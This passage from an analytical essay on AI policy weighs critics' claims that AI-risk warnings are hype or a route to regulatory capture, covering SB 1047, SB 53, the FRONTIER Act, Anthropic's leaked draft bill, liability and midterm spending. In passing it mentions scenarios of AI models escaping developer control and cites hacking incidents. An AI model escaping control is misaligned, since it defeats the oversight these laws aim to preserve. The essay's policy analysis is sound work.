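The experiments can't rule out a distraction that builds up over time. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, while the critics are talking about years of coverage. Participants could also rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, was thinking of regulators as well as the public when he called such statements "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's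 *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for distraction among institutions. They broke the critics' argument into four supposed effects of the warnings:

1. They increase hype and investment.
2. They let technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves.
3. They let companies steer discussion towards the future.
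4. They lead politicians to write laws for future AI.

For each they asked whether the thing was happening, whether warnings had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone if they had.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the last two. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline, without bringing up superintelligence. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company was using restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about risks, which it would have little reason to do if the risks were good publicity. Swoboda and colleagues also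 cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that online searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady as fear of extinction spread, and that ethics organisations had continued to receive funding.

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to check the reasoning themselves. The reasoning has two weaknesses. The critics need only one of the four effects, and interest in AI ethics could have grown but still be lower than it would have been without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A team with limited time might have to choose between removing prejudice from its training data and working on keeping control of future models, and the first may not help with the second.

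The British government made a trade-off of this kind in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. This was close to what the critics had predicted, although the government was at least as interested in crime and national security as in rogue AI.

Whether the warnings divert money from work on present harms is harder to judge. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had directed to AI safety research, and argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable puts it ahead of democratic governance and corporate accountability. The answer depends on where the grants would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving's other causes include malaria, farm animals and pandemics, so money withheld from AI safety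 probably wouldn't have paid for research on biased hiring software. In a government research budget, the two could compete for the same money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple theory of distracted individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

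### Does fear bring in money?

Some people have funded AI companies because they feared AI, including Musk at OpenAI and the donors behind Anthropic's first rounds. But their example doesn't show how an ordinary investor reacts to the word "extinction", and the money those donors put into Anthropic is tiny compared with what it has raised since.

There is much less evidence about whether warnings sway ordinary investors. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were frequent. They found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise, and think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since a startling product can both attract investors and worry people. The timing supports their view, because Microsoft made its commitment to OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the pause letter and four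 months before the statement on extinction. But Altman had been issuing warnings for years by then, and those could have influenced the investment.

Jacobin observes that the warnings haven't hurt business. Anthropic's flotation supports this, since investors paid a record sum for the shares less than three months after Coxon's warning. They may have been impressed by the danger, but they may equally have ignored it and looked at the company's sales. A better test would be to show a vendor's safety warnings to a random half of a group of corporate buyers and compare what the two halves ordered.

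There is also a problem with the incentives. A warning that AI in general is terrifyingly capable advertises everyone's AI, but the company that issues it bears the cost alone. Suppose the warning brings the industry extra profits $G$, the company's share of them is $s$, and the cost to the company in lost goodwill and political trouble is $C$. The warning pays only if

$$sG > C$$

A company that gets a quarter of the extra profits from its warnings would make money only if the industry's gain were more than four times what the warnings cost the company. Rivals that kept quiet would get the other three-quarters at no cost.

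Warnings of catastrophe can do substantial harm to the AI companies that make them. The people around Trump thought Amodei was an easy target partly because of his focus on safety. Frightened voters can also demand restrictions. Swoboda and colleagues think a company would be foolish to use extinction to distract regulators, because alarmed politicians would probably regulate its present products too. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of what they sold. Some critics reply that AI companies want to be regulated, but that accusation depends on what the rules would do to their rivals.

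A company gains more from warning that AI is dangerous if it also presents itself as the careful developer. The warning then helps it at its competitors' expense, so $s$ can be much larger. Vertesi and colleagues describe this strategy when they say companies use the language of safety to make their products stand out to investors, and they give Anthropic as an example. This seems to me the most believable version of the hype charge, but it is much more modest than the original.

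### Were the claims exaggerated?

Advertising normally makes a product look better than it is, so one way to test the charge is to check whether people who warned about powerful AI overestimated what it could do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared a range of predictions with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a milder picture of an earlier set of predictions.

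| What they predicted | Who predicted it | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | Median in the survey Epoch AI checked | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | Median in the same survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
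| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed that in April 2026 |
| Year AI solves a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still underestimated AI's progress. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027. Todd belongs to the effective altruism movement and chose which predictions to discuss, but many of them came from outsiders, and anyone can look up the scores.

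One of Todd's findings partly supports the critics. The heads of AI companies were the main group to expect too much. He estimates that what they promised in six months took between six and 18, so the people with the most to sell did exaggerate, though not by much. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast and may escape control, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, but it is still one of the more accurate forecasts Todd examined. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

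People worried about AI have sometimes raised false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. The press ran headlines calling it too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode brought OpenAI, then a small laboratory, a lot of attention, and it is probably the best example in support of the hype charge.

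A prediction can also be right about AI's abilities but wrong about their effects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns of extinction, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake, and that AI has made such workers more productive without replacing them. Todd also found no large effect on employment or economic growth so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepts that AI is real but calls the promised AI future "vaporware", a product that companies advertise and never deliver. He complains that the industry uses the term AI for spam filters, the newest models and machines that don't exist, which makes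 the imaginary machines seem more credible.

That complaint applies to warnings as well as promises. A forecast of catastrophe combines several claims, and benchmark scores bear on only one of them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to overwhelm humanity, a 20% chance that such a system would pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and a 50% chance that people would then fail to stop it:

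$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 5\%$$

If fast progress persuades them to raise the first figure to 90%, the total becomes 9%. A sceptic who puts the second figure at 1% would go from 0.5% to 0.9%. Both should be nearly twice as worried as before, but they still disagree by a factor of ten, and no maths score can show which of them is right. Evidence about the second figure has to come from how AI systems behave, as in the hacking incidents that Singer cites.

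The fact that everyone is still alive does not prove much either. Jones mocks Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, for giving a 10% chance that AI kills all humans in the next ten years. A reader who starts out thinking that 10% and zero are equally likely to be the correct figure should, after ten safe years, still give Hubinger's figure a 47% probability of being correct, because it also implied that humans would probably survive. Jones makes a stronger point in complaining that journalists repeat such round numbers without asking how anyone arrived at them.

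### Which companies warn, and which reassure

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained on a podcast in January 2026 that end-of-the-world talk was scaring people away from investing in AI. If such warnings helped sell AI, companies across the industry should be making them, and Nvidia would benefit more than most because it supplies chips to nearly all the leading developers and gains whichever of them wins. Huang has his own reasons for wanting a relaxed public and lenient rules on exporting chips, but few people know more about the demand for AI, and he seems to think the warnings reduce it.

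Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also preferred a cheerful, practical message. In 2025 he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and late that year he wrote that people should think of AI as scaffolding for human potential. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, so it profits if Altman's warnings attract customers, but it doesn't use them in its own marketing. Its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, however, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

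The contrast suggests that leaders' warnings depend more on what they believe than on what sells. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that several of them gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In June 2025, when OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, he published the essay "The Gentle Singularity". If he had been using fear to sell a product, one would expect the gloomier piece to be the later one.

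Alexander also points to experts with nothing to sell, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and about 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Gebru and colleagues had already challenged this sort of evidence in 2023, describing academics enjoying an "AI summer" as largely beholden to Silicon Valley for money. That may be true of the field, but hundreds of researchers seem unlikely to have shaded their answers to an anonymous questionnaire to help companies that don't employ them. A more likely flaw is that worried researchers were more willing to take part.

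Companies can still benefit from warnings made in earnest. A sales team can quote an academic's fears, and an executive who believes every word of a speech can also notice that it pleases investors. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2023 reply with Gebru and Bender, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the pause letter put forward a set of priorities and a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. She could be right about who benefits even if nobody wrote the letter for that purpose.

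To show that a warning was made to benefit a company, a critic would need further evidence, such as a marketing plan, a payment, or a speaker whose stated fears changed with the share price. The charge fits Coxon poorly, because he reportedly gave up equity to issue his warning. Anthropic's own statements are harder to classify, because the company both warns about AI and sells it, and markets itself partly on its reputation for caution.

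## Would the rules they support protect the leading companies from competition?

A company that frightens people about its own industry invites regulation, which costs it money, but it can still gain if the rules cost its competitors more. Sacks accused Anthropic of attempting this in 2025, and a leaked draft executive order from that November blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The charge includes effective altruists because they have funded, advised or campaigned alongside many of the people who write the rules.

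### How a safety rule could keep rivals out

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and then benefit from it more than the public does. AI safety rules could benefit the leading companies in this way because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. A safety plan takes about as many lawyers and engineers whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it costs a small company a larger share of its revenue.

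Licensing is a higher barrier, because a newcomer may run out of money while it waits for permission to train or release a model, but an established company can keep selling its existing models. A limit on open-weight models would remove some of the cheapest competition, because anyone can run such a model without paying its developer.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, named the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory in 1983. The two groups support the same rule, but they needn't meet or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason for the rule, and the bootleggers give them quieter support. Andreessen applied the theory to AI 40 years later, with believers in AI risk as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers, and Sacks in effect puts Anthropic in both groups.

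The theory is most useful for explaining the details of a law. In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that new coal-fired power stations effectively had to install scrubbers, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and mining interests in the eastern states wanted power companies to keep buying their high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have been cheaper, but it would have let power companies switch to low-sulphur coal from the west. The equivalent in an AI bill would be an expensive requirement that does little for safety but benefits a particular company. The theory also predicts that leading AI companies will support the rules and that the rules will apply to their smaller rivals.

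### The congressional fellows and RAND

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, a hostile blog post, quotes the investigation at length. An Open Philanthropy web page said the fellows would help with "drafting legislation". At least two of them attended a closed Senate meeting with the heads of technology companies.

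Politico also described a licensing plan by Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, that was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. In April 2023 Alstott sent it to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said about 40 congressional staff from both parties already had it. He said it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study AI risk, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND and soon joined Anthropic's trust, could decide how to spend both grants.

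Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would probably cement the position of a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, summed up the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". Politico also reported that Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016.

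Open Philanthropy replied that it had no role in choosing the fellows and did not use Horizon to promote particular policies. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that licensing would hit the best-resourced companies hardest. Naked Capitalism calls this nonsense, arguing that large companies can more easily afford the paperwork. Levine would be right if only the largest models needed a licence, but licensing every model would be hardest on small companies.

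In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also played a key role in President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. The order required companies that trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations (individual calculations) to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that threshold, so the order's main requirement for developers placed no burden on small rivals. The order did not require anyone to get a licence, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

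In early 2024, VentureBeat asked outsiders about the network and got mixed answers. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, said effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy, but that RAND was not set up to let anyone push an ideological agenda. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, said officials had been working on AI safety long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles".

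Politico's reports are good evidence that donors close to effective altruism bought access and that at least one person in their circle discreetly promoted licensing. They are weaker evidence of capture, because the licensing plan did not become law. The bills that passed or came closest to passing contained other requirements.

### The state laws

| Bill | Who it covers | Main demands | Outcome |
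|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Developers of models that used over $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, yearly audit, ability to shut the model down; the state can sue over serious harm | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
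| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | In its final form, much the same companies as SB 53 | Public safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047 was the bill most closely tied to effective altruist money. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which such a bill might be expected to protect from competition, all opposed it, as did Andreessen's firm. Anthropic asked for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency, and got many of them. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but did not endorse it. Elon Musk supported it, though his company xAI would have had to comply.

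Companies that check AI models were more plausible beneficiaries. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sold AI safety tools. When critics pointed out that the bill might bring it customers, Hendrycks gave up his shares. The conflict could recur, because other groups that test models, such as Apollo Research, started with help from the movement's donors and might get more work under any law that requires outside checks.

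Small companies had one serious reason to worry about SB 1047, even though few of them would ever spend $100 million on a training run. Many built their products on free models from Meta. The bill would have left Meta responsible for modified copies of its models unless the modifications cost $10 million or more. Meta might have responded by releasing less, which would have hurt the small companies that relied on it.

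Newsom raised a different objection when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the special power to sue over harm. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. But after he signed the bill, OpenAI was "pleased", according to a letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025), which also lists Meta among the companies that approved of the law's direction. One of the bill's sponsors was Encode, a youth-led group that had also sponsored SB 1047. SB 53 mostly asks large companies to publish and follow plans like those the leading ones had already written, so complying required little extra work from them. A newcomer has to write such a plan from scratch,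 but only after its annual revenue passes $500 million.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of RAISE, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that the fines could endanger smaller companies, an objection that would be odd if he wanted to shut them out. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, answered that the bill did not apply to those companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then had it rewritten to resemble SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

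Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress to override state AI laws with a single federal standard, and Sacks led a late attempt to put one into the annual defence bill. That attempt failed in December 2025, the second such defeat in a year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Anthropic had opposed the earlier attempt, which would have banned state AI laws for ten years.

### The federal bills of 2026

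In March 2026 the White House published a framework that still called for Congress to override state laws, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. By contrast, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill that would have required anyone training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to hand over, on request, the code, training data and model itself for government testing. Biometric Update called these duties "unusually muscular".

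The main proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act. Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft on 4 June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the draft, the government would license auditors instead of AI companies. The auditors would judge whether a company was following its own safety plan and whether it was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe.

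The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. This split the people who worry most about AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that many safety groups opposed the draft, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but "net-negative as written". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) noted that industry and labour groups also objected. That week, OpenAI made its own proposal for a federal office that would test the most capable models but not "approve or block deployments".

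Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override fewer state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise that Trahan's office published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was less enthusiastic, partly because the bill would give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included protection for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

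In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill covered only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and promised that it would spare smaller innovators red tape. Readers can check this against the numbers in the bill.

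### What the FRONTIER Act would cost a newcomer

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies by computing power, revenue and spending on AI. Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A company that also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months must write a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed auditor that reports at least every six months.

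An Nvidia H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so training a model with $10^{26}$ operations would take around 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million.

The companies and compliance costs below are invented. Compliance costs $5 million a year for a company that needs the yearly audit and $20 million a year for one that also needs a licensed auditor. The leader's revenue is close to what Anthropic was earning in September 2026.

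| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Compliance cost | Share of revenue | Share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up using small models | $10 million | $20 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rich newcomer with a model above $10^{26}$ | $20 million | $400 million | $5 million | 25% | 1.25% |
| Established challenger | $1 billion | $2 billion | $5 million | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Market leader | $65 billion | $40 billion | $20 million | 0.03% | 0.05% |

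Costs of this size are unlikely to keep out a company that can raise over $1 billion. The newcomer relies on investment, and $5 million is just over 1% of the $400 million it spends on AI each year. Supporters of the capture theory have in mind comparisons with revenue, and by that measure the newcomer's burden is about 800 times the leader's. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would take an eighth of the newcomer's AI spending, and the theory would be much more plausible.

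The fines are harder on small companies because the maximum is $1 million a day for each violation, whatever the company's size. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost the newcomer $30 million, which is more than its yearly revenue and about what the leader earns in four hours.

The threshold could also miss important models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained one model above the threshold, but it wouldn't have to publish reports on the models below it. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would escape the bill entirely, and regulators could raise the threshold but not lower it. Newsom's objection to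 SB 1047 therefore looks stronger than it did in 2024. It also looks less likely that the threshold protects the leaders from clever, low-cost competitors, since those competitors could stay under it.

### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

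The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures but lets the commerce secretary issue an emergency order directly. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

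The evaluators would certify themselves instead of needing a licence, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did find improvements on FRONTIER, including better rules on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

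Anthropic was soon on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). A spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had openly advocated since June, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

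A company that drafts the law it will be supervised under, and makes itself hard to stop, is close to a textbook case of attempted capture. But the draft doesn't fit the accusation that Sacks and Andreessen make. Undemanding audits are cheap for newcomers too, and every developer benefits if the government can't easily block its models. The draft would protect the industry from the government more than Anthropic from its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic acted out of fear, because the administration had already punished it once and it worried more about unfair enforcement than weak enforcement.

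Hashim and LawAI attacked the bill within days, although both had ties to effective altruism. Hashim used to run communications for CEA, and LawAI grew out of the movement and took Open Philanthropy's money. In Andreessen's account, they should have been the Baptists who gave Anthropic respectable cover.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Sincere safety worries and commercial interest are hardest to separate in the case of open-weight models. A developer that has released a model's weights can't recall them, and users can train away its safeguards. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, another group that Open Philanthropy funded, argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release this way. Restricting open releases for that reason would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from some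 competition.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by how much risk they add to what people can already do with search engines or closed models. They found that existing research rarely measured this added risk. The Commerce Department reached a similar view in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them.

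Smaller companies were divided about how much the weights mattered. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told VentureBeat that his company guarded its weights for business reasons and that language models posed no existential threat. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs doubted that weights were "the key enabler of bad actors". Both companies competed with Anthropic and OpenAI, so they too had an interest in the answer. Ian Bremmer, a political risk consultant, thought it wrong to assume that the push to secure weights came "purely" from "cynical business calculations".

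None of the bills in the table above would have banned open weights outright, and neither would FRONTIER. FRONTIER lists releasing a model's weights as a change that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and an emergency order would normally extend to modified copies. That could discourage a cautious company from releasing the weights of its best model, but a developer with a smaller model would not be affected. Effective altruists have made arguments for restricting open-weight models, but Congress has so far been unwilling to use them to create the barrier that Andreessen fears.

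### Money in the midterm elections

Both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First and its affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $20 million |
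| Money raised | Over $75 million by June 2026 | No comparable public total |
| Spending by late June | $22–24 million | Most of the nearly $28 million from "pro-safety" groups |
| Aim | Light federal rules that replace state ones | Candidates who favour AI safety laws |

Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports the donations from Andreessen and Horowitz, and WYSU (2026) reports the fundraising total for Leading the Future. The group had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action, the non-profit that received Anthropic's money, is tied to three super PACs. Non-profits of its kind don't have to name their donors, so it is unclear how much of its other money, if any, came from effective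 altruists.

Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI. NOTUS calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own laws. One of its first targets was Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, the only race up to June in which the two sides opposed each other directly. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the pro-safety side had hoped to claim credit for electing an outspoken supporter of AI regulation. The pro-safety side did not succeed. Fortune found that AI companies had spent millions across 35 elections for very little return, and in Oklahoma both sides planned to support the same congressman, Kevin Hern.

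Leading the Future's non-profit arm admitted to running fake accounts on X, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. The group called the accounts parodies by an outside vendor. OpenAI said it did not direct the group. Altman defended Brockman's donations as a way to "fight back" against competitors, but Transformer noted that Leading the Future existed before the network Anthropic supports.

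Democrats won both houses in November. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though AI seemed to decide few races outside some local ones. These results are hard to attribute to the groups' spending, because candidates who favoured regulation may simply have belonged to the winning party.

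The political spending was the opposite of what Andreessen's theory predicts. He and Brockman paid to stop state safety laws, and most of the large companies lobbied to override them. Anthropic is the exception. Its support for SB 53 and for pro-safety candidates could reasonably be explained by belief in the rules or by self-interest, and its public positions would look the same in either case. It already had a safety plan, so it may benefit from rules that force rivals without one to catch up.

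Opposition from OpenAI and Meta doesn't prove the laws harmless either, since a company may fight a rule that costs it money even if the rule costs smaller companies more. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether fewer companies are entering the market. If AI companies start holding their revenue just under $500 million or their training just under $10^{26}$ operations, the laws are costing them enough to change their behaviour. French firms cluster at 49 employees in the same way, because many labour rules begin at 50.

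### Would product liability do the job instead?

In September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for help to slow down, Sacks told them to do it by themselves and to stop seeking an approval process or an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline them, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nathan Leamer, the director of Leading the Future's advocacy arm, similarly argued that existing laws on fraud and defective products are enough, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

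Others in Trump's circle disagreed. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that by May 2026, Hegseth wanted stricter controls on advanced models and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to show new models to the government voluntarily. In June, Trump signed an order that took Wiles's approach.

Liability has advantages as a safeguard against capture. Nobody needs a licence, there is no specialist agency for companies to influence, and a careful company pays nothing unless its product hurts someone. The European Union will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person can claim for a defective program without proving that its maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. The industry has also been less supportive of liability when others proposed expanding it. One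 of the main complaints about SB 1047 was that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models.

The larger problem is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident has probability $p$ and would cause damage $L$, a company worth $W$ expects to pay only

$$p \times \min(L, W)$$

Suppose a company is liable for the accidents it causes, and there is a 1% chance of one that does $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Anthropic, worth around $1.5 trillion at its flotation, could in principle pay for all the damage, so it has a reason to spend up to $1 billion on prevention. A start-up worth $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million, and spending more than that on prevention would lose its investors money. Liability gives neither company a reason to prevent an accident that kills everyone, because no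 one would be left to claim damages.

Liability therefore puts more pressure on large companies than on small ones, while a fixed compliance cost does the opposite. It would burden new competitors less than the FRONTIER Act, but partly because they could risk causing damage they can't pay for. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, as for drivers. Fairly priced insurance against the start-up's accident would cost at least $1 billion a year, half of what the company is worth, and would be a far greater barrier to entering the market than an audit.

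## Do effective altruists want to stop or ban AI?

Some critics think effective altruists want to make AI development illegal. A few do. More would like a pause if the whole world took part, and many want only regulation. The loudest calls to stop have come from related groups, chiefly the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and PauseAI, which share some people and donors with the movement.

### Demands short of a pause

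The mildest demand is that companies publish what they are doing about safety. California's SB 53 requires this, and Anthropic and Encode backed it. A stricter demand is testing by outsiders, which the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest companies. Bullock of LawAI, which grew out of the movement, praised the bill. Licensing is stricter still, since a company would need permission to train or release a model. Alstott of RAND and Altman, who is not an effective altruist, proposed it in the spring of 2023.

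Weiss-Blatt, whose map of AI safety groups Sacks relied on, thinks the movement really wants policies at the strict end of this range. *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt's article in Techdirt, accuses the movement of pressing governments for "a strict licensing regime", limits on open-source models, and civil and criminal penalties for developers. It also collects old forum comments in which members advised one another to talk about malaria nets in public and say less about AI. Those comments give outsiders a reason to distrust a mild public position. But most are from 2011 to 2020, and they are about whether to mention AI risk to newcomers, not how the law should treat AI companies.

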